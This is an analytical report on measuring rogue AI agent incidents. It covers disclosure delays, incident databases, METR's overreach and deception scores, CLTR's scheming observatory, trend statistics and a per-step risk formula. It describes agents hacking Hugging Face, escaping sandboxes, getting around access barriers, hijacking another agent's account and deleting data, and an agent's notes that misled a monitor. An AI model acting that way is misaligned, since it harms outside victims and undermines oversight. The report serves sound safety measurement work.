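Incidents have also affected public bodies. Parnes (2026), in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, cites a false tip that an Anthropic model sent to police in Philadelphia on 18 July. He gives delays of 72 days in that case, 84 days for OpenAI's notice to Australia, and about four months for a case involving Google's Gemini. His article is an opinion piece from a security vendor, so these figures carry less weight than dates from the developers' own reports.

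### From event to detection to notification

Reports from the developers and AISI give enough dates to calculate most of the delays. Where a report gives only a month, the table shows the shortest and longest possible delays.

| Incident | Began | Detected | Outsiders told | Days to detection | Days to notification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents at Hugging Face | 11 July | 19 July | 20 July | 8 | 9 |
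| Anthropic, earliest of the three July disclosures | April | 24 July | 27 July | 85–114 | 88–117 |
| Anthropic, early Opus 4.6 | January | August | Date not given | 182–242 | Not known |
| AISI's cybersecurity challenge | 25 July | 28 July | By 4 August | 3 | At most 10 |

The time in OpenAI's row starts at the first compromise of Hugging Face's production servers, not at the warnings that began in May. For Anthropic's first three cases, 27 July is the date Anthropic sent its notices. On 30 July, it was still trying to reach one of the organisations.

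Most of the delay came before detection. After finding a problem, OpenAI told Hugging Face within a day, Anthropic contacted the affected organisations within three days, and AISI took no more than a week. Earlier detection would therefore have helped in the two longest cases, but a rule requiring prompt notification after discovery would have made little difference.

Developers also cannot count on victims to notice an incident. Hugging Face did, but the two organisations that Anthropic reached in July had not detected anything.

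An agent's own notes can also mislead automated monitoring. Anthropic ran one of its after-the-fact monitors on the Mythos 5 transcript, and it flagged only about 1% of the agent's actions. The monitor had relied on the agent's notes, which described the environment as simulated. When Anthropic removed the notes and showed it only the agent's actions, it flagged about 50%.

A broader count suggests that long delays are common. IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* reports on 59 public incidents collected by Manifold Security, a company that sells AI security products. The median time from an agent's first action to public disclosure was 70 days. This measures something different from the table, because a company may tell a victim privately long before it tells the public. The count also excludes undisclosed incidents.

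### What the counts can be divided by

The 2026 reports, unusually, give some measure of exposure. In AISI's evaluation, agents overstepped in 10 of 122 runs (8%). Mythos 5 did so in 9 of its 43 runs (about 21%) and GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of its 35 (about 3%).

Anthropic's first review covered 141,006 runs. Its own post reports three incidents in six runs, or about one run in 23,500, because the attack on one company happened in four of them. Lebanon24's *تحذير أميركي.. ماذا لو خرج الذكاء الاصطناعي عن السيطرة؟*, which summarises an article sponsored by a security vendor, instead says that one laboratory disclosed six incidents in that number of evaluations.

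AISI's rate is roughly 1,900 times higher, but the two rates are based on different kinds of runs, so the ratio doesn't measure how much more dangerous AISI's agents were. AISI counted runs of one difficult challenge in which every agent had internet access. Anthropic counted all the runs in which it thought Claude could have got online, and it does not say how many of them actually had a connection. If only 1,000 did, for example, Anthropic's rate would be one in 167.

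Anthropic later searched about 481 million transcripts, including training runs and many evaluations unrelated to cybersecurity, and found no further case as serious as the four already known. Most of those transcripts probably gave the agent no opportunity to break into anyone's systems, so the rate of four incidents in 481 million is little evidence of what happens when an agent has one.

For OpenAI, even the numerator is unclear. Wijk and colleagues say that it launched tens of thousands of agents in the ExploitGym experiments, and about 700 of them joined the attack. This could count as 700 failures or as one incident, because the agents read the same messages and recruited one another, so their decisions were not independent. AISI's 10 runs have a milder form of the same problem, since later agents picked up accounts that an earlier one had left behind.

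None of these figures is a failure rate for a product on sale. The testers had switched off safeguards, the agents had been told to attack something, and some of their tasks were impossible. The model behind most of the Hugging Face attack was never meant for customers. Anthropic ran the transcripts of its first three incidents through the cybersecurity filters on its public models and found that the filters would have blocked all three. The safety check built into its coding product would have caught two. These are the developer's own tests, but the results are plausible because the filters were designed to stop hacking and the agents were hacking openly.

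For developers, the most important rate would be how often agents overstep their limits in everyday internal work. US congressman Greg Casar asked Anthropic how many times in the past year a model deployed inside the company had acted outside its authorised container. In a letter of 2 September, Casar (2026) complained that Anthropic had not addressed the question in its reply.

The incidents still affected outsiders who had not agreed to take part in a test. Hugging Face had to deal with a real break-in, and fake people pressured the open-source maintainer. The filters that would have protected them are also missing when developers try out their newest models.

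It is harder to say how much the incidents reveal about ordinary use. Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely when nobody has told the agent to attack anything, but in its own simulations of coding and data jobs unrelated to cybersecurity, Mythos 5 tried to get past the limits of its sandbox in about 60% of runs. The OpenAI agent that attacked the package store in May had only been asked to fill in a spreadsheet.

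## How incident databases decide what to count

Most claims about the number of agent incidents rest on public databases, whose totals differ widely. *Rogue AI agents spark calls for jail time* (Mawson, 2026) reports 30 incidents in the Vienna Agentic Incidents Database since 2022. The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* had about 19,533 entries by 1 December 2026.

Most of the gap comes from what each database collects. The table below also includes METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a small catalogue of cases where agents deliberately went against their users' intentions. The sizes of the AI Incident Database and AIAAIC come from the snapshot that Wang and colleagues took for their study of failure modes.

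| Database | What it collects | Entries | As of |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Alleged harm or near harm from any AI system | 1,505 | 17 June 2026 |
| OECD monitor | News of incidents and hazards from any AI system | About 19,533 | 1 December 2026 |
| AIAAIC | Incidents and controversies involving AI, algorithms or automation | 2,249 | 17 June 2026 |
| Vienna Agentic Incidents Database | Incidents involving autonomous AI agents | 30 | 5 October 2026 |
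| Agent Incident Registry | Public disclosures about agents, including research demonstrations | 487 | 5 September 2026 |
| METR's catalogue | Agents deliberately acting against the user's intention | 44 | Compiled for a February–March 2026 report, updated since |

### Sources and entry rules

An event can enter a public database only if somebody discloses it. Digital Trends' *AI giants are probing ‘tens of thousands’ of security incidents* relays an Axios report, based on unnamed sources, that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of cases of problematic agent behaviour. Some were ordinary internal tests, and many were not public. Outsiders can't check the figure, but if it is roughly right, the databases contain only a small fraction of the cases developers know about.

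Some public events are also more likely to be recorded than others. Mengesha and colleagues note that databases built from news favour sudden, dramatic events reported in English over slow or diffuse harm. Editors' choices also affect what is recorded. The AI Incident Database added 148 incidents between May and July 2026, and Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, warns readers not to treat the clusters among them as a measure of where harm is common. Kosovo has a large cluster because he looked into manipulated election videos there and then searched back through the local press. The 148 include old cases, one dated January 2020, and only 11 belong to his group for agents, cybersecurity and operational misuse.

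Entry rules also affect the total. Editors of the AI Incident Database accept or reject reports under a growing set of rules, because people still disagree about what counts as AI and what harm it causes. The OECD uses software to select entries, and it also includes hazards, interpreted broadly. Its entries for 1 December include two cases in which nothing had gone wrong: a former OpenAI researcher's warning that advanced AI could destroy asset values, and a plan by Nvidia and SpaceX to put a data centre into orbit.

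The Orca AI Incident Archive, which the company FlashLabs opened in September 2026, has 354 records on the security of AI agents. According to Mynavi News' *AIエージェントのセキュリティ事案354件、実被害は127件* (2026), 85 of them are research, 70 concern policy, and only 127 involve confirmed harm. A journalist could therefore accurately report 354 or 127, depending on whether they count all records or only those with confirmed harm.

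### What counts as one incident

The AI Incident Database groups press reports under the incident they describe. The entries in its *AI agent systems* listing have between 1 and 34 reports each, so a count of reports would mostly measure publicity.

Incidents are hard to count because editors must decide where one ends and the next begins. They split Anthropic's July 2026 disclosure into three incidents, one for each model. They counted the AISI evaluation, in which agents overstepped in 10 runs, as one incident, even though it involved models from two developers. The attack on Hugging Face by about 700 agents is also one incident. An older entry covers extortion campaigns, North Korean schemes to get IT jobs, and ransomware sales under a single incident number.

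One entry can also represent many harms. Mengesha and colleagues used a language model to estimate that 12 entries from 2025, about chatbots that encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it, covered between 10,014 and 110,025 cases. The total is so large because some entries summarise many cases. By contrast, the OECD's *Autonomous AI Agents Cause Data Breaches and Accelerate Cyberattacks* (2026) has its own entry although it describes a general problem with agents and no particular event.

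Duplicates are another source of error. The OECD monitor's front page has two entries for what appears to be one breach of Canadian government networks. One of these entries also includes an unrelated British test in which OpenAI's models broke into a simulated network, and that test has no entry of its own.

Wang and colleagues searched two archives and found 979 candidate records, of which only 29 were duplicates across the archives. About 3% of the remaining 950 candidates were therefore in both, so neither archive is complete on its own. Biologists use the overlap between two samples of animals to estimate how many they never caught, but this requires samples that are close to random and independent. Kumar and colleagues rule out such an estimate for their own sources, which don't meet that condition.

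The AI Incident Database dates three Anthropic incidents to 30 July 2026, the day the company disclosed them, although the earliest began in April. A monthly chart of these dates would show a jump in July that reflects one company's announcement rather than when the incidents began.

Many other details are missing. IT Brew reports that Manifold Security's collection of 59 agent incidents includes a fully disclosed root cause for only 24% of them and the exact model and agent version for 12%. These gaps make it hard to compare one model's record with another's.

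### The Agent Incident Registry

Kumar and colleagues built the Agent Incident Registry to make these decisions explicit. They searched 17 kinds of source, including incident databases, security advisories and court records, and found 602 candidates. A curator checked every proposed match, and the team merged 115 duplicates, leaving 487 records. They set aside another 52 leads because they could not retrieve a supporting source.

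Each record covers one event, one campaign or one distinct vulnerability. A malware campaign gets a single record no matter how many victims it has. Deepfakes, audits of biased output and disputes about training data are out of scope.

The registry separates harm that a real person or organisation suffered from harm that somebody only showed to be possible. It also records who acted, which was the agent itself in 380 records. In 69 others the AI system was the target, and in 36 a person acted on its output. In the remaining two records, somebody had only elicited a response from the system.

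The main analysis covers the 336 records in which a generative AI agent acted, and excludes physical systems such as self-driving vehicles. Of these records, 81 (24%) involved actual harm. The share across the full registry is 38%, partly because 43 of the 44 records on physical systems involved harm.

Neither percentage is the chance that an agent will cause harm. Both depend heavily on how events came to light, as the figures for all 487 records show:

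| How the event came to light | Records | With actual harm | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack or attempted attack in real use | 110 | 92 | 84% |
| Safety failure with no adversary | 92 | 87 | 95% |
| Responsible disclosure of a vulnerability | 199 | 2 | 1% |
| Research demonstration | 86 | 3 | 3% |

A researcher who finds a flaw usually reports it before anyone gets hurt. If researchers reported twice as many flaws next year, the share of records with actual harm would fall even if agents were no safer. A single independent research site supplied 75 of the 336 records in the main analysis, none of which involved actual harm. Excluding that site raises the share from 24% to 31%, and excluding the ten largest sources raises it to 40%.

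### Harm and autonomy in the registry

In the main analysis, 8% of the records on assistants involve harm, compared with 54% of those on fully autonomous systems. Kumar and colleagues decline to conclude that autonomy is dangerous, although the difference looks like strong evidence for it. The reason is clear from their counts in the table, which combines their four routes into two and gives the number of records with harm out of the total.

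| How the event came to light | Assistants | Approval required | Semi-autonomous | Fully autonomous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real-use attack or safety failure | 6 of 7 | 2 of 2 | 40 of 52 | 30 of 33 |
| Disclosure or demonstration | 1 of 76 | 0 of 23 | 0 of 117 | 2 of 26 |
| All records | 7 of 83 (8%) | 2 of 25 (8%) | 40 of 169 (24%) | 32 of 59 (54%) |

Most of the difference in harm rates disappears when records are compared within each route. Among real-use attacks and safety failures, harm is about as common for assistants as for fully autonomous systems. The overall rates differ because disclosures and demonstrations make up 76 of the 83 assistant records, compared with 26 of the 59 records on fully autonomous systems. If the fully autonomous records had the same mix of routes as the assistant records, about 15% of them would involve harm instead of 54%.

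Kumar and colleagues made a similar adjustment across all 487 records. The adjusted shares were 42% for assistants, 41% for systems that require approval, 34% for semi-autonomous systems and 45% for fully autonomous ones. They treat these results cautiously too, because some of the underlying groups contain only one or two records.

The adjustment doesn't show that autonomy is harmless. An agent that acts without approval may be more likely to do real damage, so its failures may be more likely to come to light as safety failures than as demonstrations. Correcting for how a failure came to light would then remove part of the effect it was meant to isolate. A proper comparison would need the number of runs at each level of autonomy and systems that differ in little besides autonomy, and the registry has neither.

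It also can't show which controls work. The sources behind 390 of the 487 records do not establish whether a control worked, and no record establishes how much access the agent's tools had. The second reviewer could see the first reviewer's labels while checking them, so Kumar and colleagues report no measure of independent agreement.

The registry belongs to a company, Enkrypt AI. The paper's authors, who list Anaconda as their affiliation, disclose that their employer sells agent-security products and acknowledge that this conflict of interest bears on what they collected and how they coded it. They had planned a correction process independent of the employer, but it was not running when they froze the data. A security vendor benefits from a long list of incidents, but Enkrypt AI warns on the project's page, *Agent Incident Registry* (2026), that the counts reflect who publishes and not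 who gets attacked.

The registry is better suited to finding gaps in safety tests. InjecAgent's 1,054 test cases for agents are all prompt injections, but the registry's safety failures include destructive commands and publications that nobody had requested. An agent could therefore pass every InjecAgent test and still delete a database as Replit's agent did.

### METR's catalogue of deliberate overreach

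Of its 44 incidents, METR found 18 in its own evaluations of models that developers had shared with it, took 24 from public documents, and received 2 anonymously from companies. Of the public cases, 21 come from Anthropic's system cards (the reports it publishes with new models) and 3 from an OpenAI blog post. Anthropic's large share may simply reflect how much it publishes.

METR's catalogue is a partial count. METR identified more than 100 solutions in its own evaluations as cheating but included only those it found most interesting. It also left out tests designed to provoke misbehaviour.

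METR scores each incident on two scales:

- **Overreach** is how far the agent knowingly went beyond its intended scope.
- **Deception** is what the agent did to avoid detection or conceal its actions.

Each scale has four tiers, based on how much oversight it would have taken to catch or stop the agent. The lowest covers behaviour within the bounds of the task. Higher tiers cover agents that get around routine security or monitoring, and the highest covers agents that resist an active investigation or an attempt to shut them down. Claude Opus 4.7, an Anthropic model, then places each incident within its tier. It rates overreach by how hard it would have been for a person to do the same, and deception by how hard the behaviour would have been to discover reliably.

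Deployers can use these scores to judge how much oversight they need, but the scores don't measure loss. An agent could score low on both scales after wiping out a company's records by mistake and admitting it, and a harmless shortcut could score high on deception if the agent covered it up. Opus 4.7 is probably grading some of its own behaviour, since seven of the incidents come from its own system card. METR adds that public descriptions are often too brief to grade with confidence.

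Of the 44 incidents, 25 involved both overreach and deception. In 5, the agent took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review. No agent effectively disabled a monitor or erased evidence from its logs, and METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught every case if someone had used it.

That conclusion offers only limited reassurance, because the catalogue can include only incidents that somebody noticed. An agent that evaded monitoring would probably not appear in it. METR says it cannot rule out much more severe incidents that companies missed or did not report. A monitor can also misread a complete log, as Anthropic's did with Mythos 5.

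### PocketOS in three databases

The deletion at PocketOS was one event, but it can count as three, one or none.

The AI Incident Database lists the deletion as one incident with three press reports. A second deletion of the same kind might not raise the incident count, because the editors can file a new case as a "variant" of a known one if it has the same causes, harms and AI system. This avoids repetition, but a failure that keeps happening can still look like one incident.

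The OECD monitor also records one incident, but lists real estate among the industries affected. PocketOS serves car rental firms, so the software may have misclassified it as a company that manages rented property. Anyone using the monitor to count agent incidents in real estate would include PocketOS by mistake.

METR's catalogue doesn't include the PocketOS incident, because its public cases come from developers' documents and this account came from a customer. Even a wider search might not have added it, because METR counts only deliberate acts against the user's intention, and the agent may have mistaken the volume it deleted for a test volume.

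A count of affected businesses would give yet another answer, since many rental firms lost their bookings in the same nine seconds.

### What aviation can and cannot learn from reports

Aviation has much longer experience with incident reports. NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System collects voluntary reports of safety problems from pilots and other aviation workers. Kumar and colleagues point out that NASA combines several reports of one event into a single incident, but still states that its reports cannot show how often such events happen in total or establish a stable trend. People choose whether to report, and their willingness can change even when the safety of flying stays the same.

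Reporting laws can also distort the figures. Kumar and colleagues cite the VERIS Community Database, a public collection of security breaches, whose maintainers warn that legal requirements skew which cases it contains. New disclosure rules for AI could raise the number of recorded agent incidents even if agents' behavior did not change.

Aviation can still measure its safety because it also has data on deaths, which are hard to overlook, and on passenger miles, which measure exposure. The AI Incident Database cites an 81-fold fall in deaths per passenger mile since 1970. Agent incidents are much easier to miss than deaths in air crashes, and there is no public figure comparable to passenger miles for how much work agents do.

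## Whether incidents are becoming more frequent

Public reports of AI agents going wrong rose steeply between October 2025 and March 2026. It is much less clear whether agents went wrong more often per hour of work, because nobody has published how many hours they worked in those months.

A longer series in the AI Index, Stanford University's yearly collection of statistics, covers every kind of AI. It shows 149 incidents in 2023, 233 in 2024 and 362 in 2025. Williams and Scurrell (2026) interpret this growth of about 55% a year in *The Watchtower Imperative* as a sign that companies deploy AI faster than they can make sure it is safe. The series provides little information about agents, because a deepfake fraud can count the same as an agent deleting a database.

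### The Loss of Control Observatory

The most detailed figures on agents come from the Loss of Control Observatory. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR), a London think tank, runs the project with funding from the UK's AISI. *Scheming in the wild*, by three CLTR researchers (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026), explains how the Observatory finds incidents that newspapers never report.

They look for scheming, the covert pursuit of goals that users or developers did not intend. They also count "scheming-related" behaviour, in which an AI system acts against its user's wishes without hiding it, or hides something without any sign of another goal. For example, an agent that deletes files against orders and immediately admits it can count.

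Their evidence is transcripts that users share on X (formerly Twitter). A transcript records what the user typed and what the AI system wrote or did. Some users link to the whole conversation, which is hard to fake. Others post a screenshot, which is easier to fake but can show an agent working outside a chat window.

The researchers processed the posts in four stages:

1. **Collection.** Software searched X for posts that mentioned AI, contained a word suggesting either scheming or alarm, and included an image or a link to a chat. It found 3,391,950 posts from 12 October 2025 to 12 March 2026.
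2. **Screening.** A cheap language model threw out posts that clearly had nothing to do with scheming. It had instructions to keep borderline cases, and 183,420 posts remained.
3. **Scoring.** Claude Opus 4.6 read each remaining post with its images and scored the strength of the evidence from 0 to 9. To count, a post needed at least 5, which meant clear evidence and no equally plausible innocent explanation. The model had to choose the lower score when in doubt. Only 895 posts qualified.
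4. **Grouping.** The researchers merged posts about the same event and left out experiments. This produced 698 incidents.

The paper's abstract calls all 183,420 posts transcripts, but fewer than one in 200 contained good enough evidence to count.

The result depends heavily on the cut-off. Of the 698 incidents, 516 scored exactly 5, so a cut-off of 6 would have left only 182. To check the model's scoring, two researchers rated 52 posts. Their agreement with each other was 0.70, where 1 is perfect agreement, and the model's agreement with their combined scores was 0.77.

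That is a good result, but 52 posts are too few to reveal rare errors, which matter when there are so many posts. If the model wrongly accepted one post in every 1,000, about 180 of the 895 would be false. A steady error rate wouldn't explain a steep rise in reports, though, because false reports would increase only as fast as posts.

The incident with the highest score, 8, began when an agent proposed a change to matplotlib, a widely used Python library. After the maintainer rejected the change, the agent published a blog post accusing him of gatekeeping and prejudice. The agent's owner later shared its standing instructions, none of which explicitly called for anything like this.

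In another case, an operator revoked an agent's access to Discord, a chat service, and the agent took over a different agent's account to keep posting.

Some of the material falls outside what NIST, NSA and CISA would call a control incident. The chatbot Grok told a user for months about review queues and ticket numbers that did not exist, which was deception, but Grok was not working as an agent. In another case, an agent managing a cryptocurrency fund sent about $270,000 worth of tokens to a stranger who had manipulated it, so an outsider directed the action.

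### From a fivefold rise to a plateau

Shaffer Shane and colleagues found 65 incidents in the first 32 days of their data and 319 in the last 32, 4.9 times as many. Their statistical tests indicate that the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance, but the tests can't rule out a change in what people use or post.

The increase did not continue at that pace. The table converts CLTR's later figures into daily rates.

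| Period | Incidents | Per day |
|---|---|---|
| 12 October to 12 November 2025 | 65 | 2.0 |
| 9 February to 12 March 2026 | 319 | 10.0 |
| Peak in March 2026 | Not given | 10.5 |
| June 2026 | About 158 | 5.3 |
| July 2026 | 306 | 9.9 |
| 30 days to 7 August 2026 | About 339 | 11.3 |

The July count made headlines because it was nearly double June's, but June was a low month. July's 306 incidents were slightly fewer than the 319 in the 32 days to 12 March. Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* quotes CLTR's figure of 11.3 incidents a day for the period to 7 August, which was a record but only 8% above the March peak. The apparent trend depends on the starting month, with a fivefold rise since October but a dip and recovery since March.

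Some of these figures are more reliable than others. Eastern Eye's *AI is lying, bypassing safeguards and ignoring instructions* (2026) reports more than 300 incidents for July. The exact count of 306 comes from a short secondary account, Daily News' *UK Report Reveals Sharp Rise in AI Loss of Control Incidents*, and the June figure is calculated from the 93.67% increase that article reports.

The running total is less certain. Daily News gives 1,664 incidents by August, while Eastern Eye gives more than 1,600 for 2026 alone. These figures are unlikely to both be right, because the first month's 65 incidents all date from 2025, which would leave at most 1,599 for 2026.

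### A security vendor's count

*Agent-Inflicted Damage* (Halamish and Tokarev, 2026), published for the data security vendor Cyera, found a jump at around the same time. Halamish and Tokarev sorted 7,246 public records of AI incidents from September 2023 to May 2026, first with a language model and then manually, and verified 344 as relevant to businesses. In 188 of those, an AI system harmed a company's live systems with no attacker involved.

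They found 27 cases from January to November 2025 and a sharp increase from December. If the 188 cases include these 27, the other 161 could all date from the six months after November, although some may be from 2023 or 2024.

The article's detailed figures are unreliable. Its text gives 65 deletions and 19 cases of financial harm, but its chart gives 69 and 10. Its three main categories add up to 218, which matches neither 188 nor 344. The count also draws on the AI Incident Database and the OECD's monitor, so it is only partly independent of them. It does support the Observatory's finding that there were far more cases after the autumn of 2025 than before.

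### Why surveys of firms give such high numbers

More than half of UK firms say an AI agent has "gone rogue" and affected their business or their customers, according to the headline of a September article on the technology site TechRadar (Cawley, 2026, *Over half of UK firms say an AI agent has gone rogue*). TechRadar tagged the article with the name of Dataiku, which sells software for building and managing AI. If Dataiku sponsored the survey behind the headline, it had a commercial interest in the result.

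The headline omits who answered, how the question defined "rogue", and what period it covered. A manager might use the word for a malfunction, such as overpaying the plumber in the office example, or for an agent that acted on a fraudster's invoice.

Even a careful survey of this kind would not measure how often agents fail, because a firm answers yes once whether it had one incident or 100. If each run of an agent has a one-in-1,000 chance of going wrong, a firm that has made 700 runs has an even chance of at least one failure. After 3,000 runs, the chance is 95%. The share of firms answering yes could therefore climb from half to nearly all because firms ran agents more, even if the agents stayed as reliable as before.

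Asking about "confirmed or suspected" incidents raises the share further. If the office manager finds $900 missing, suspects the agent, and fills in the questionnaire before learning that a clerk took the money, her office counts as a firm with an incident. One unfounded suspicion in a year is enough for a firm to answer yes, and a firm with many agents has many occasions for suspicion. News about rogue agents could also raise the share by making managers more suspicious, even if incidents were no more frequent. A useful survey would ask for confirmed incidents in a fixed period, separate them by type, and ask how many runs the firm's agents had made.

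### Wider definitions and better detection

The number of recorded incidents can rise without agents becoming less reliable if people start to count more kinds of event. This could easily happen, since *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) found no agreed definition of an AI incident as of July 2025. Its own working definition includes near misses. NIST, NSA and CISA have since included events that harm nobody in their definition, so a company that adopts it may report more incidents than it did the year before.

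The Observatory's researchers applied one scoring scheme to the whole period, so wider definitions don't explain the rise they recorded over the winter. It is unclear from press accounts of the July figure whether the search terms or the scoring had changed by then.

The Observatory's name can still mislead. According to Eastern Eye, the Observatory defines a loss-of-control incident as any case with clear evidence suggesting scheming or related behaviour. An agent that invents test results can qualify even if its user can switch it off at any moment, which most people would not call a loss of control.

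News coverage of one incident count can also add to another. The OECD's monitor has an entry for the July surge, titled *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns*. The software that sorts the monitor's articles labelled a news story about more than 300 incidents as an incident itself.

Better detection and fuller disclosure have a similar effect. Anthropic, for example, did not find the January break-in by its early Opus 4.6 until August. Eurasia Review's *How We Will Know We Have Lost Control Of AI* describes further unintended actions by Anthropic's models, which the company disclosed on 9 October. One model submitted a sensitive form on a real website, and several of the actions occurred during regular use.

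The Observatory has improved the detection of incidents. Shaffer Shane and colleagues report that the AI Incident Database contained only a small fraction of the incidents they found. A rise from an old figure in that database to a new one from the Observatory therefore does not show that incidents have become more frequent.

The Observatory used the same search method from October to March, so better searching does not explain the 4.9-fold rise in its data. Users may have become better at noticing odd behaviour, but they may also be noticing less of it, since someone who leaves an agent to work overnight sees less of what it does.

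### More attention

People may also have posted more because the subject was in the news. Shaffer Shane and colleagues tested this by comparing incidents with the wider pool of posts that passed their first screen. Those posts increased from 31,159 in the first month to 53,449 in the last, or 1.7 times. Dividing one increase by the other gives:

4.9 ÷ 1.7 ≈ 2.9

The number of incidents per post nearly tripled. The researchers, using daily figures, calculated a factor of 2.94. If attention alone had driven the rise, incidents and posts should have grown at about the same pace, and that factor would have been close to 1. The researchers also compared incidents with posts that merely mentioned AI with a negative reaction. Those posts increased only 1.3 times.

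The correction is rough and could be too large or too small. The 1.7-fold increase includes posts about real incidents, so dividing by it removes some real growth along with the effect of publicity. But publicity can also change the quality of posts, which the correction misses. After a screenshot of a misbehaving agent goes viral, more users may attach screenshots to their own complaints, and more complaints would then pass the test. Shaffer Shane and colleagues accept that better evidence from users could explain part of the result.

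The published accounts give no comparable number of posts for July, so even this rough correction is impossible. The news about OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face also came out that month, which could have prompted people to report misbehaviour they would otherwise have ignored.

The OECD notes on its incident monitor's page that AI incidents seem to be getting more news coverage but have fallen as a share of all AI news. This is a reason to distrust rising incident counts that rely on news reports. The falling share doesn't show that AI is getting safer, because it also falls when journalists write more about other AI topics, such as company profits.

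### More use

Dividing by posts does not correct for how much people use agents. Posts measure how many people complain, and a developer who runs ten agents all night may post no more often than one who runs a single agent for an hour, even though the ten agents have far more opportunities to go wrong.

Use of AI agents very probably grew while the Observatory was collecting its data, because several agent products came out during that time. OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people connect to their email and other accounts, was released in November 2025, so it had few or no users in the first month of data. It was involved in several of the incidents from February and March. Eastern Eye reports that software developers using AI at work posted most of the 2026 cases. Developers were also the main customers for the new coding agents.

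The number of reported incidents is the product of how much agents are used, the incident rate and the share of incidents reported. If the 1.7-fold increase in posts captures the whole change in reporting, the remaining 2.9-fold increase must be the combined effect of changes in use and in the incident rate.

| If the use of agents grew | The incident rate must have |
|---|---|
| Not at all | Risen 2.9 times |
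| 2 times | Risen by about 45% |
| 2.9 times | Stayed the same |
| 5 times | Fallen by about 40% |

All four rows fit the Observatory's data equally well. Shaffer Shane and colleagues say that their method cannot count the times an AI system could have schemed but did not. They suggest that developers' internal monitoring could provide that number. Until someone publishes such data, nobody can tell from these counts whether the incident rate rose, fell or stayed the same.

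Repeating one test under fixed conditions would avoid the problem. AISI's result of 10 out of 122 runs has the denominator that the Observatory lacks, but one measurement can't show a trend.

"Use" also covers changes in what people allow agents to do. Halamish and Tokarev argue that wider permissions, rather than smarter models, caused the jump in December. An agent allowed to delete files without asking can do damage that an agent limited to suggestions can't, so wider permissions could raise the incident rate even if the model stayed the same.

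The evidence given for this is timing, which is inconclusive. Between November 2025 and February 2026, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all released new models, including Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.3-Codex. Permissions changed over the same period, so a monthly count of incidents can't separate their effect from that of the new models.

### Whether the harm is getting worse

The Observatory reports that a growing share of the incidents it records fall into its higher severity classes. Eastern Eye attributes this to the degree of deception or misalignment involved, and reports that most incidents caused no significant harm. Like METR's scores, these classes don't measure the size of a loss.

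Deception and large losses often don't occur together. In one of the more damaging cases that Shaffer Shane and colleagues describe, the coding agent Claude Code deleted an organisation's live infrastructure, including two and a half years of student submissions. In another, a user asked Google's Antigravity, a coding tool, to clear a cache, and it erased an entire drive containing years of photographs and client work. The researchers say misunderstood instructions could explain these losses better than scheming. Most of the other harm in their data was small or easy to reverse, partly because programmers usually keep backups and earlier versions of their code.

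Cyera's figures also mostly concern software. Halamish and Tokarev classify 137 cases as real-world damage, and nearly half of these are deletions of data or code. They expect such crude failures to give way to hidden corruption of data, which would be harder to notice and therefore to count. Their figures don't yet test this forecast.

None of these counts records the loss from each incident, in money or in people affected, and compares it across periods, so they can't establish a trend in severity. Even with that information, a few months would probably be too short, because a single very large loss can distort the average. Total harm could also have grown with the number of incidents, even if the average loss stayed the same.

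## Whether more capable agents cause more incidents

A more capable agent can be safer on every task and still cause more incidents, because people use it more. The total depends on three factors:

incidents = runs × chance of an out-of-scope action per run × share not stopped

A run is one attempt at a task, and an out-of-scope action is anything the agent tries to do outside its operator's limits. The last factor is the share of those actions that no permission, monitor, person or defence at the target blocks in time.

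Suppose companies run an agent 1,000,000 times in a year. It tries something out of scope in one run in 10,000, and 20% of those attempts succeed, so there are 100 attempts and 20 incidents. The next model is half as likely to try something out of scope, but companies run it ten times as often. If 20% of attempts still succeed, there are 500 attempts and 100 incidents, five times as many as before, even though each run is half as likely to cause one.

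Incidents rise if the product of the changes in the three factors is above 1 and fall if it is below 1. In the example, the product is 10 × 0.5 × 1 = 5. With ten times as many runs, the number of incidents would stay the same if the chance per run fell to a tenth, or if it halved and the share that gets through fell from 20% to 4%.

### Longer tasks

Counting runs hides how much an agent does in each one. Suppose it has the same small chance p of overstepping at every step, where a step is a single action such as opening a file or sending a payment. The chance that it oversteps at least once in n steps is:

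1 − (1 − p)^n

If p is one in 100,000, a run of 10 steps has about a 0.01% chance of going out of scope, and a run of 1,000 steps has about a 1% chance. In the office example, paying one bill might take 10 steps and closing the year's accounts 1,000. The agent is then about 100 times as likely to go out of scope while closing the accounts, even though the chance at each step is the same.

Longer runs alone don't raise the total number of incidents. A hundred runs of 10 steps have the same combined risk, about 1%, as one run of 1,000 steps. The total rises when agents take more steps overall, for instance when an office lets its agent close the accounts, which a person used to do.

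In real agents, p varies and one step can affect the next, but the formula assumes otherwise. Much of the risk arises when an agent meets an obstacle, as the agents did at Replit and PocketOS. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report on a model released in September, reports a test in which each run began just after the agent had hit a barrier, such as being denied access. The older GPT-5.6 Sol looked for a way round the barrier in 64% of runs, and GPT-6 Astra did so in 19%.

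If every obstacle carried the same risk, an Astra agent that met five obstacles would have a 65% chance of trying to get round at least one, about the same as a Sol agent that met only one. Longer tasks could therefore cancel Astra's whole improvement over Sol. The percentages don't apply to ordinary use, because the test mostly covered low-stakes situations and OpenAI ran it without controls that would plausibly have stopped many of the attempts.

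The risk per step can also grow during a run. When Anthropic reminded Mythos 5 which systems were in scope, the reminder lost much of its effect within three turns. In such cases, a formula based on the early steps underestimates the risk of the whole run.

Oversteps can also cluster. AISI placed Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, partway through sabotage to see whether it would continue. *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* (Verma and Tkeshelashvili, 2026) reports that it did so at twice the rate of its predecessors. If oversteps cluster while the average risk per step stays the same, fewer runs go wrong than the formula predicts, but each bad run contains more harmful actions.

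Agent runs can also affect one another, so the number of bad runs can jump from almost none to hundreds at once. About 700 of OpenAI's agents joined the attack on Hugging Face after reading the same messages.

### How much work agents do

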